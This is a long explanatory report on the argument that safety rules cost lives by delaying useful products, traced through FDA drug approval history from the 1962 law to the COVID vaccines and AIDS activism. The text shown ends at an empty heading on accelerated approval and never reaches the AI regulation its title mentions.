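# The access argument against safety regulation: its record in medicine and its use against AI rules

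## What is the access argument, and what has to be true for it to hold?

In January 1963 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, issued new rules for testing drugs on people. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe, and Congress wanted closer control. Some critics of the draft rules said the rules would deny important new drugs to patients who "might need them urgently as a lifesaving measure", in the words of an FDA press release that Nichols quotes in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (1991).

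Their objection is an early case of the access argument, the claim that a safety rule does net harm by keeping a beneficial technology from people who need it, especially the poor. Almost any safety rule delays something useful, as its defenders can admit. Someone making the access argument claims that the delay does more harm than the rule prevents. People still make this argument. In July 2026 Cover, in *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients*, accused the agency of stalling treatments in a dispute over Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder.

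The argument takes three forms, because a rule can delay a product, discourage anyone from inventing it, or raise its price.

Delay is the easiest loss to show, because the product already exists and its maker wants to sell it, but patients must wait while a regulator checks the evidence. *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* (Seidman 1977) quotes a spokesman for the American Medical Association who thought that holding back a good drug for long trials might well lead to more deaths than doctors would prevent by learning every side effect. A critic can measure this kind of loss by finding a country that approved the same drug sooner. *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that an approval took 20 months on average and that foreign regulators had approved some important drugs faster.

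Deterrence is harder to measure. Testing costs money, and a company that doubts it will earn the money back does not start. The drug maker Parke-Davis sent the FDA 27 pages about a new product in 1938, 12,370 pages about a contraceptive in 1962 and some 72,000 pages about an anaesthetic in 1968. A drug for a rare disease has few buyers and may never earn back the cost of testing. Nobody can list the drugs that companies did not invent, so economists' estimates of what the 1962 drug law cost depend a good deal on how many they assume there were.

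The claim that safety rules raise prices depends mainly on whether they keep competitors out. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), both senior FDA officials at the time, put the cost of a single pivotal trial (a large trial on which an approval rests) at $30 million to $150 million. They hoped that cheaper testing would remove a standing excuse for high drug prices. But cheaper trials alone may not lower prices, because once a company has paid for its trials, it charges what buyers will pay. The economist Sam Peltzman thought the 1962 law had raised prices by keeping competitors out.

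### How the FDA approves a drug

A 1906 federal law banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but companies could sell new drugs without permission. According to Marc Law of the University of Vermont, makers of patent medicines and their allies in Congress blocked a stronger law until 1937. That year, more than 100 people died after a Tennessee firm sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. In response, Congress introduced premarket approval in 1938, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Companies had to submit evidence only of safety, and an application took effect after sixty days unless the FDA rejected it.

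Under the 1938 law, a company that was still testing a drug could give it to almost any doctor who signed a form, and thalidomide reached American patients that way. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to let it onto the market because its maker had not tested it properly. By then the company had given out more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets through 1,200 doctors. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten women who had done so early in pregnancy gave birth to babies with deformities. This harm came through early access, and the approval rule stopped it from growing.

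Since 1962 a company has had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. It first submits laboratory and animal results and a plan for human trials. Nichols describes the steps that followed as of 1990. Phase 1 took about a year and tested doses and safety in up to 50 people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase 2 took two years or more and gave the drug to 100 to 300 patients, most often with a matched control group on a placebo or the standard treatment. Phase 3 took about three years and enrolled several hundred to several thousand patients, enough to detect less common side effects. The company then submitted all its findings, typically 100,000 pages or more, and waited close to three years for a decision.

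The FDA is changing what it accepts as proof that a drug works. The law asks for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA long took the plural to mean two trials, although since 1997 it has been allowed to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results for a related disease. In their February 2026 article, Prasad and Makary made one trial the default. Former officials interviewed for Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) disliked how the agency had developed and announced the change. Makary resigned in May, as Bascom and Cooper note in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026), but the agency kept the plan and set it out in a June draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance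 on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), thinks that under the draft the FDA may have to justify any demand for a second trial, even though the legal standard stays the same.

### False approval and false rejection

A regulator makes a false approval when it lets through a drug that does not work or does harm, and a false rejection when it keeps out or delays a drug that helps. Unless someone gathers more evidence, a stricter standard means fewer false approvals but more false rejections.

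Prasad and Makary calculate that one trial at the usual statistical threshold passes 250 of every 10,000 ineffective drugs by chance, and that requiring two successful trials cuts this to 6. As the FDA notes in its June draft, whether 250 is a lot depends on how many of the candidates work. Suppose 1,000 candidate drugs each go through a single trial that detects nine out of ten working drugs. If 300 of the candidates work, about 270 working drugs and 18 useless ones pass, so 6% of the approvals are false. If only 50 work, 45 working drugs and 24 useless ones pass, so about a third of the approvals are false. A single trial therefore works well only in fields where scientists understand the disease and aren't guessing at treatments.

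The right balance between false approvals (type I errors) and false rejections (type II errors) also depends on the disease. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), a review of the statistics, describes work by Lo and colleagues on this point. When a disease is always fatal, rejecting a good drug may well be worse than approving a bad one. For high blood pressure, which many existing drugs already treat, rejecting one more good drug does patients little harm. Dying patients who argue that they can't wait therefore have a respectable statistical basis for a looser approval threshold for some diseases, but not for dropping the threshold altogether.

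The harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to trace than the harm from delaying or rejecting a useful one. A doctor can examine a child injured by thalidomide and name the cause, but nobody can do that for a patient who died a year before a useful drug came out, because that patient died of the disease. Critics of the FDA conclude that it will lean towards caution, since a false approval brings hearings and headlines and a false rejection usually brings neither.

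That is plausible, but there is pressure from the other side too. According to an FDA oral history, several of the agency's reviewers complained at a 1974 Senate hearing that they had been pressured to approve drugs they considered unproven or unsafe. Companies with a drug to sell and patients who know its name are easy to see, while the people who stay wholly out of sight are those who would have been saved by a drug that nobody developed.

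### The wealth version

The broadest version of the argument does not depend on any particular product. Wildavsky (1980), in *Richer is Safer*, observed that between 1870 and 1970 almost every rise in wealth had come with a fall in accidents and disease, and asked why the government should make people poorer to make them safer. In a version for the *Financial Analysts Journal*, Wildavsky (1981) added British figures in which death rates rose at every age as income fell. People with more money eat better, see doctors sooner and live in safer places. If the money itself protects them, any sufficiently expensive rule will cause deaths.

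In 1992 the White House used this reasoning against a proposed workplace rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to limit exposure to hundreds of airborne substances in construction, farming and the maritime industries. It expected the rule to prevent 8 to 13 deaths and 31,000 illnesses a year. On 10 March James MacRae of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews new rules, wrote to suspend the review. MacRae divided the highest estimate of the rule's annual cost, $163 million, by $7.5 million, an estimate of how much regulatory spending might cause one death. That estimate traced back to an essay by Ralph Keeney, a professor of systems science. The calculation gave 22 deaths a year, more than OSHA expected the rule to prevent.

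Twelve Democratic senators called this "cruelly insensitive". The economics journalist Jonathan Marshall defended it in Reason's *Regulation* (1992), arguing that deaths from lost income are real even though no one can say who died. Marshall also quoted John Graham of Harvard, who thought many regulatory costs fall hardest on the poor.

GAO's *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992) gave the main reply. It agreed that wealth and health go together but said OMB had not shown that greater wealth causes better health. Education and social class affect both, and sick people earn less. Keeney had called the calculation illustrative, and he told GAO that OMB had not applied the model properly. OMB also did not count the 31,000 illnesses. GAO added that even if construction workers bore the whole cost in their industry, they would lose $29 a year each, too little to damage anyone's health.

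That last point is weaker than it looks. By Keeney's figure, the $145 million cost in construction would mean some 19 deaths among 5 million workers, or one in about 260,000, an effect too small to rule out by intuition. The objection about cause and effect is stronger. The 22 deaths have no support without a causal link. Even if there is one, the same calculation would count against any expensive rule, whatever its purpose. GAO also found that in Keeney's data death rates for men hardly changed once family income passed $20,000, so any harm would fall on poorer households. Graham could have cited that finding. The wealth version cannot identify a product or the people who lack it, so there is little to check in any one case.

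### Five conditions

An access argument about a named product and a named group can be checked, and it holds only if five things are true.

1. The product works. If it does not, the people waiting for it lose nothing by waiting. Hope is a poor guide here: in January 1990 the FDA had allowed trials of more than 80 AIDS-related drugs, and on past experience fewer than 20% would get through.

2. The rule is what keeps it away. It has to be the binding constraint, meaning the obstacle whose removal would change who gets the product. Often that is a price, a shortage or a lack of doctors. For AIDS patients in the 1980s it was partly the science, because medicine had few drugs against chronic viral infections and no change in the rules could release a drug that did not exist.

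3. The people named would get it. Those who argue for access tend to speak for the poor or the dying, and the early supply may go to someone else. From 1962 until about 1980 a doctor could telephone the FDA and ask for an unapproved drug for a very sick patient. It was quick, but it only helped patients whose doctors knew what was in trials, and those tended to be doctors close to academic medicine.

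4. The harm of a mistake falls on those who accept the risk, and can be undone. A dying adult may reasonably gamble on an untested drug. The babies whom thalidomide injured had agreed to nothing, and the law did not oblige doctors to tell the mothers that the drug was experimental. Nor does it help to withdraw a drug afterwards if the injury is permanent.

5. No milder rule would give both early access and evidence. Where one would, the argument is a case for changing the rule and no case for abolishing it. The FDA's answer to its critics in 1963 was of this kind: to save a life, a company could add a new doctor to a trial by telephone.

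### An invented example

Nobody knows whether a drug works until the trials end, so in practice that condition has to be judged by probability. Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year and a new drug has a 30% chance of working. The drug will save 5,000 lives a year if it works, but its side effects will kill 1,000 people a year if it doesn't. One more year of trials will show whether it works.

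Releasing the drug a year early saves an expected 1,500 lives (30% of 5,000) and loses an expected 700 (70% of 1,000). The net gain is 800 lives, so the access argument holds. With these figures, it would hold for any drug with more than a one-in-six chance of working, because a working drug would save five times as many people as a harmful one would kill.

All this assumes that the trial continues and that a bad drug comes off the market after a year. But patients who can buy the drug have little reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo. If early release ends the trial, doctors could easily miss a bad drug's harm for years, because it adds 1,000 deaths to the usual 50,000, a rise of 2%. If the drug stays on sale for five years, the expected loss is 3,500 lives, and early release leads to a net loss of 2,000.

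| Chance that the drug works | Net lives if a bad drug sells for one year | Net lives if a bad drug sells for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −400 | −4,000 |
| 30% | +800 | −2,000 |
| 50% | +2,000 | 0 |
| 70% | +3,200 | +2,000 |

The break-even chance has risen from one in six to one in two. In general, if a working drug saves *b* lives a year, a bad one takes *c* lives a year, and a bad one stays on sale for *T* years, releasing the drug a year early saves lives on balance only when its chance of working is above *cT* / (*b* + *cT*). In this example, a drug with a 30% chance of working no longer meets that condition if a bad drug would stay on sale for a little over two years.

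Some drugs work so well that this problem doesn't apply to them. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its effect later showed up in national death statistics. The effect of the drug in the example, which prevents at most one death in ten, would be much harder to spot without a trial.

The totals also don't show who the 1,500 people are. If only well-insured patients can pay for the drug in its first year, early release may save lives on balance but do nothing for the poor patients on whose behalf people demanded it. A milder rule might preserve the gain of 800 by giving patients who cannot join the trial access to the drug while the trial continues. AIDS activists won such a scheme, the parallel track, but opponents feared that even this would disrupt the trials.

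## Did stricter drug approval after 1962 cost lives?

Since the early 1970s, economists and doctors have tried to replace invented figures like those above with real ones, mostly for a single American law. Their work makes it very likely that stricter drug approval after 1962 led to additional American deaths by delaying useful heart, asthma and infection drugs for years. The number of deaths is much less certain, because the best-known totals rest on assumptions that later evidence has weakened. Part of the delay also came from slow reviews, which Congress later sped up without lowering the standard of proof.

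### From thalidomide to the 1962 law

A German company began selling thalidomide in 1957, and the drug eventually went on sale in more than 40 countries. The American application reached the FDA in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, was still looking into reports of nerve damage in 1961 when news came out that the drug caused birth defects. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, and the scandal led Congress to pass it in 1962 as the Kefauver-Harris amendments.

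The 1962 amendments required proof that a drug works, gave the FDA control over human trials and advertising claims, and ended the automatic approval of applications after 60 days. In their 1978 study *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas put the average wait between application and approval at 7 months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967, though they called the data crude.

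Critics have long pointed out that thalidomide was unsafe and that the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 law. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, makes this point in *Deadly Overcaution*, as does Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*. The critics are right that requiring proof of efficacy would have made no difference to the injured babies. But American women got thalidomide from doctors who were supposedly testing it, and the 1962 law's new controls on trials closed that route. The dispute about lost lives is therefore mainly about the efficacy requirement and the long reviews.

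### Peltzman's calculation

Sam Peltzman published a study of the 1962 law in 1973, and most later work on the law either builds on it or criticizes it. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) retraces his argument.

Peltzman first estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 law, assuming that drug makers respond to demand after some delay. Using figures for 1948 to 1962, Peltzman related the number of new drugs each year to the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and to spending on doctors, then used the same equation to forecast the years after 1962. It predicted 41 new chemical entities a year, which are molecules that nobody has sold before and exclude new strengths and combinations of old drugs. Companies introduced 16 a year, about 60% fewer than predicted, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

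If the 25 missing drugs were ineffective, the law was working as intended. Peltzman checked this in two ways. First, he looked at ratings by hospitals, by panels that advised state welfare agencies and by the American Medical Association. These experts rated fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective, both before and after 1962. Second, he looked at sales. Doctors and patients should abandon a bad drug once they have tried it, so drugs that had passed the FDA's new test should have kept their sales better than older drugs did, but they did not.

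Peltzman's last step was to estimate in dollars what consumers lost from the missing drugs. A patient who would pay $10 for a drug that costs $6 gains $4 by buying it, which economists call consumer surplus. If the drug never appears, the patient loses that $4. Peltzman added up such losses from drug companies' sales data and put the cost to consumers at $350 to $450 million a year, against $100 million saved on drugs that did not work, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985). He made rougher guesses for two effects the sales data could not show, a loss of $200 million through delays to especially effective drugs and a saving of less than $50 million through fewer injuries. Overall, he estimated that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases. The White House cited the study in its 1975 economic report.

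Peltzman's main result is a dollar figure, not a count of deaths. Sales are also a doubtful guide to health. Gieringer notes that worthless and even harmful patent medicines once made their sellers a lot of money. The check on sales is doubtful too, because doctors can easily miss a modest effect on deaths.

### Was the law to blame?

Peltzman's equation accounted only for demand, so anything else that made new drugs scarcer after 1962 counted as an effect of the law. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, who might have become more careful even without the law. Safety testing had also become more thorough and more expensive. The slowdown in new drugs began some months before the amendments took effect, and other countries had one too.

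The FDA attributed the fall in new drug approvals to the easy discoveries having already been made. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told a Senate committee in the 1970s that medicine already had antibiotics, diuretics, tranquillisers and many other drugs unknown a generation before, and that approvals were also falling in England, France and Germany. The economist Martin Baily had tried to separate the effect of depleted research opportunities from that of regulation, and found in data for 1954 to 1969 that both mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of depletion became too small to detect.

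They then used Britain as a comparison. British companies had access to the same science and had been through the same scare over thalidomide. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. The table gives the number of new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per $1 million spent on research, in 1963 dollars.

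| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and the late 1960s, the number of new drugs produced per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. Because it fell in Britain too, something besides American law was making drugs harder to find. After 1971, when Britain began to demand proof of efficacy, the number fell by more than half in Britain and by about a quarter in the United States.

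Grabowski and colleagues attributed the whole British decline to other causes and only the extra American decline to the law. They estimated that the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug within a decade (by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3), which accounted for a little more than a third of the total increase. They thought the method understated the law's effect, since British firms also developed drugs for the American market and had to meet American rules. But they had only two years of British figures from before 1962, so an unusually good year or two could distort the comparison. Their result is still more believable than Peltzman's, and both the law and other causes contributed substantially to the decline.

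Schmidt said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years, which would mean the lost drugs were of little value. Experts had no agreed list of important drugs to check this against, but most academic lists showed a decline. New chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of prescription drug sales by the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 made up only 5.5% by the end of theirs. That share fell by a slightly larger proportion than the number of new drugs, which dropped from 233 to 76. If the law had mainly kept out drugs that few doctors wanted, the share should have fallen much less.

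The older drugs, though, were much worse than Peltzman's experts suggested. From 1966 the FDA had National Academy of Sciences panels review the drugs that companies had brought to market under the 1938 law, and by 1984 the agency had ruled about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Peltzman counted new molecules, while the panels judged every product, including combination pills and rival versions of the same drug. The FDA's review shows that Americans had been spending money on many useless medicines, but not that the new molecules that never reached the market after 1962 would have been useless.

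The shortage of new drugs did not last. The FDA's main drug centre approved about 47 novel drugs a year from 2016 to 2025, more than the 41 a year Peltzman forecast without the law, even though companies still have to prove efficacy. The comparison is loose because the recent count includes biological drugs such as antibodies, and each new drug now costs far more to develop.

### Britain's drugs and practolol

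In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs available in Britain and the US. In nine areas of medicine between January 1962 and March 1979, three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the US. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many came to Britain first as came to the US first. The US was the 51st country to approve rifampin, a tuberculosis drug, and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. The FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain.

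The drug lag lasted into the 1980s. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in the US between 1977 and 1987, 114 were already on sale in Britain, and had been for more than five years on average. The Competitive Enterprise Institute cites these figures from a study whose researchers also found only a small difference in how many drugs each country withdrew for safety reasons. This is evidence against the idea that waiting had spared Americans many dangerous drugs.

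In his most quoted claim, Wardell estimated that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients. Practolol is a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers its workload. Donald Kennedy, then the FDA commissioner, had cited it as a drug that Americans were lucky to have missed. The FDA had held back a group of beta blockers because it suspected that some caused tumours, and had demanded long animal studies.

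Practolol turned out to be a poor example. Its maker, ICI, had withdrawn the tablets in Britain in the mid-1970s because they damaged some patients' eyes, permanently blinding some, and scarred the lining of the abdomen in others. Wardell knew the drug was toxic and argued that heart patients would gladly accept the risk for the benefit. Perhaps many would have, but the first British patients to take it had no warning of these injuries.

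The wider claim about beta blockers had better support. In the early 1980s, large trials showed that two others, timolol and propranolol, reduced deaths among people who had survived a heart attack, so delaying the whole group did lead to more deaths. Wardell also noted that Sweden, which had a strict regulator, had approved another, alprenolol, for this purpose three years before. At 10,000 lives a year, a three-year delay would mean 30,000 American deaths.

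That figure is probably too high, because the FDA was not the only obstacle. The agency approved propranolol for angina in 1974, and American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. From then on they could have given it to heart attack survivors, but they lacked a large trial showing that it saved lives. Wardell blamed the FDA for this as well, arguing that its demands had tied up researchers in repeating old work for about seven years. That is a fair complaint about how the agency used its powers, but it supports running better trials much more than selling drugs without them.

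The same doubt about what held treatment back applies to high blood pressure. Wardell attributed the fall in American stroke deaths after 1973 partly to a national campaign that taught people about blood pressure and partly to new FDA managers who cleared a backlog of drugs. The campaign would have helped little if patients had already been taking the available medicines.

Gieringer, who wanted the FDA to inform patients about new drugs and let them decide, tried to estimate from death statistics how many deaths delays in approval had caused in total. Gieringer listed the diseases in which drugs had clearly helped, estimated how much of the fall in deaths was due to new drugs, and assumed that a delay in approval postpones all later benefits by the same length of time. Gieringer estimated that new drugs had reduced the annual death rate by 33 to 68 per 100,000 people from 1960 to 1977, mostly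 by preventing strokes and other deaths from high blood pressure.

In a country of about 220 million people, that comes to between 73,000 and 150,000 fewer deaths a year by 1977. If each of those drugs had arrived a year late, about that many more people would have died over the whole period, or roughly 4,000 to 9,000 a year. Gieringer called the figures best guesses, based on mortality statistics and talks with medical experts, and a drug's real effect depends on how many people take it.

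These losses have to be weighed against the harm a slower regulator prevents. Gieringer noted that most injuries from new drugs had happened abroad, in countries with looser rules. In 1982, after the FDA had begun to speed up, it approved the arthritis drug Oraflex on a fast track, partly on foreign data. The drug soon had to come off the market after harming 61 people in Britain and 11 in the US. Eleven victims are few compared with the thousands of deaths a year attributed to delay. Even if those totals are several times too high, delay probably caused more deaths than it prevented in the 1960s and 1970s.

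### What faster review did

In 1992 Congress tried to shorten the wait without changing what companies had to prove. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA promises to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. By the 2000s the deadline was ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority drug. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

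In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the extra speed did more good than harm. They combined data on drug sales, FDA review times and the dates of safety withdrawals. They estimated that the law gained consumers $7 to $20 billion and drug makers $7 to $11 billion, and they converted the total into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the most harm the law could have done, they assumed that it caused every safety withdrawal among drugs submitted in its first ten years, and that no patient had benefited from any of the withdrawn drugs. On those assumptions, the loss was about 56,000 years of life.

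The gains look large, but nobody counted patients who lived longer. Philipson and colleagues valued the drugs by what people paid for them, much as Peltzman had, and both ends of their range work out to $100,000 per year of life. Their estimate of harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with serious side effects. A companion estimate by Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 to $31 billion and the loss from reduced safety at no more than $5.6 to $16.6 billion. The gain from faster approval still exceeds the loss, but by as little as $1.4 billion at the unfavourable end of both ranges.

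In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved just before a deadline with all others. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. They first reported such problems in 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the rest.

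The FDA immediately disputed the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce them, and that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton had pointed out that the agency approves most new drugs at or just before the deadline. In July, Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black box warnings, accused the FDA of missing many in its own records, and released the raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005, against 5% of 226 others.

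That means about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The gap is too wide to attribute to chance, but with so few cases a few corrections can change its size considerably, as had just happened. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since reviewers tend to take longest over drugs that worry them. The argument went on for years. After Carpenter published a follow-up in 2012, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that it contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs.

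Carpenter and Philipson also measured different things. Philipson and colleagues estimated what patients gained when reviews became faster overall. Carpenter compared drugs within the faster system and found more safety problems among those approved just before their review deadlines. Both could be right, and in that case the sensible reform is more reviewers and looser deadlines, which is close to what Carpenter recommended in an interview with the Harvard News Office (2008). Wardell had similarly argued in 1979 that 100 more skilled reviewers, at a cost of $5 million, would do more good than the 600 new inspectors the government had just authorised.

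New drugs now usually reach the US first. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that 32 of the 46 novel drugs its drug centre approved in 2025, or 70%, reached the American market before any other. The agency met its deadline for 44 of the 46 and approved 39 without sending the application back for more information. Nearly three-quarters went through at least one of the faster routes for serious diseases, such as accelerated approval. A new voucher scheme, whose first product was an old antibiotic that its maker wanted to relaunch, aims to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two.

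The pace has picked up in 2026, with another 46 approvals by 9 October, according to the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). The drug lag that Wardell measured has largely reversed even though companies still have to show that their drugs work, so much of the old delay must have come from understaffing and poor management. But comparisons with Europe can no longer show how much harm the efficacy requirement itself does, because European regulators require proof of efficacy too.

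### Half a year of COVID vaccine delay

Mulligan applied Peltzman's reasoning to the COVID-19 vaccines and concluded that a six-month delay in approving them would cost the US about a trillion dollars. Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine by 13 January 2020 and made its first batch for trials by 7 February. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

The simplest version of the estimate counts only deaths. Mulligan assumed 500,000 COVID deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, so a six-month delay would result in 225,000 more deaths. He valued each life at $2.1 million, far below the usual $10 million or so, because the people who died of COVID were mostly old or ill and had on average about four healthy years left. This puts the loss from the delay at $0.47 trillion.

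But without a vaccine people also stay at home, which reduces production. Mulligan had earlier estimated that closing all non-essential activity would cost $4.3 trillion in six months and reduce private production by about 25%. If the arrival of a vaccine raises production by 5%, a six-month delay costs about $0.85 trillion in lost activity. Mulligan then assumed that people with a vaccine would go out more, so that deaths would fall by only half. This adds $0.26 trillion, for a total of $1.11 trillion. With other assumptions about production and deaths, the total ranges from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion.

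About three-quarters of the central figure is economic activity, and it depends on the assumed 5%. Doses were also scarce. Even with a $20 billion federal programme paying for manufacture before approval, companies had distributed only about 14 million doses by the end of December 2020, enough for 7 million people. The programme's main achievement was that factories did not have to wait for the FDA, but Mulligan assumed that a delay in approval would delay every later step, including manufacturing, by the same amount of time.

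The calculation also starts from a vaccine already known to work. In June 2020, six months before the authorisation, the large trials that showed this had not begun. Releasing a vaccine then would have meant giving an unproven product to millions of healthy people. The trillion dollars is better read as the cost of waiting half a year needlessly once the evidence is in, and as a reason to pay for trials and factories early. The actual wait after the results was a matter of weeks, though if each week costs some $40 billion, even that wait is worth shortening.

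Mulligan also makes a point that applies beyond the pandemic: people waiting for a product turn to substitutes that nobody has to prove work. During the pandemic, American schools closed for months and children lost a good deal of learning, with little evidence that the closures slowed the disease. An account of a delay should include the harm done by such substitutes.

### How strict should the standard be?

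Peltzman, Wardell and Mulligan all ask whether approval came too late. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the standard of proof that would minimize expected harm for different diseases, counting both false approvals and false rejections. They found the usual standard, which passes 2.5% of ineffective drugs, too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for mild ones.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose half of all candidate drugs work, a trial gives a working drug a 90% chance of passing at the usual standard, and a false approval does *r* times as much harm as a false rejection. Regulators then do the least harm by approving a drug when its measured benefit is at least 1.62 + ln(*r*)/3.24 standard errors above zero.

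| Harm of a false approval compared with a false rejection | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a working drug passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 18% | 99% |
| Equal | 5% | 95% |
| Three times | 2.5% | 90% |
| Ten times | 1% | 82% |

The usual standard is right only in the third row, where approving a bad drug is three times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That ratio may be reasonable for high blood pressure. For a cancer that has no treatment and kills nearly everyone within a year, the first row fits better, and the FDA should approve drugs on much weaker evidence.

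The best standard is stricter if fewer of the candidate drugs work, and for the deadliest diseases few usually do. If only one in ten works, the best standard in the first row lets through about 6% of useless drugs instead of 18%. If one in five works, the most anyone could expect of the AIDS drugs in trials in 1990, it lets through about 9%, still more than three times the share under the usual standard.

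## What did AIDS activists win, and why did some later ask for slower approval?

AIDS patients demanded a looser standard for deadly diseases thirty years before Isakov and colleagues calculated one. On 11 October 1988 ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power), a protest group formed in New York the year before, blockaded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, with slogans including "I Got The Placebo". Within four years the FDA had adopted two reforms they wanted, the parallel track and accelerated approval. In 1994 several of the same activists asked the agency not to approve a new AIDS drug too soon, because companies were selling drugs that doctors did not know how to use. The access argument was right about some of these drugs, and supplying drugs early worked best when a good trial ran at the same time.

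### What ACT UP asked for

In 1988 Americans with AIDS had one approved drug against the virus, AZT. It had cost $10,000 a year when it came out, and ACT UP thought that half of people with AIDS could not tolerate it. To get anything newer, most patients had to join a trial. According to ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), only about 7,000 people, fewer than 0.5% of infected Americans, had enrolled in one. Many trials compared new drugs with AZT, so they turned away people who could not tolerate it and most needed an alternative.

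The agenda called for patients to sit on the committees that design trials, and for trials to admit women, drug users, prisoners and poor people. It also demanded lower prices, more research on the infections that kill people with AIDS, and an end to placebos. But ACT UP did not want Congress to repeal the efficacy requirement. Jim Eigo, a member, told a federal committee in May 1989 that the group disagreed with "the radical deregulators of the right" (quoted in Harrington 2001, *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*). Gregg Gonsalves, another member, recalled in *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* (The Nation) that the group's mantra was "Access AND answers".

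Deregulators were still useful allies to the activists. A White House task force under Vice President George Bush had been pressing the FDA to move faster, and about a week after the protest the agency announced rules that let it approve some drugs after phase 2 trials.

### The parallel track

The FDA already had an expanded access program for very sick patients, but few companies applied. ACT UP proposed one that would start earlier. Once small trials had shown a tolerably safe dose and some sign that a drug worked, the company would begin controlled trials and, at the same time, supply the drug to patients who had no other treatment and could not join a trial because they were too ill, lived too far away or took medicines the trial did not allow. Their doctors would report side effects, and approval for sale would still depend on the trials.

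Researchers feared that patients would stop volunteering for trials. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991) recounts that Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, shared this fear until activists talked him out of it. If the parallel track took only people who could not join a trial, it would not draw volunteers away. Trials might even improve, because patients who had joined only to get the drug were not always following the rules.

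Fauci announced his support in June 1989 without warning the FDA. In September Bristol-Myers began giving away ddI, a chemical relative of AZT, to patients who could not tolerate AZT or were getting worse on it, while federal researchers started three trials for 2,600 patients. Harrington (1996) estimates that 16,000 people got ddI through the giveaway, but Harrington's later account in *TAG at 20* gives more than 35,000. The FDA's figure was 26,000.

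By November the free programme was growing fast while the trials were short of volunteers, and some researchers blamed the programme for the shortage. Bristol-Myers replied that patients in the programme could not have joined a trial anyway. Levi found little hard evidence for either view, because nobody had arranged an independent evaluation. But the trials continued, and the FDA used the results of one of them to approve ddI.

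The parallel track also left the company with a strong reason to finish its trials, since it could not charge for the drug until the FDA approved it. Bristol-Myers still got good publicity, and it introduced ddI to most of the doctors who treated AIDS before approval, when the law normally forbade any promotion.

### Accelerated approval

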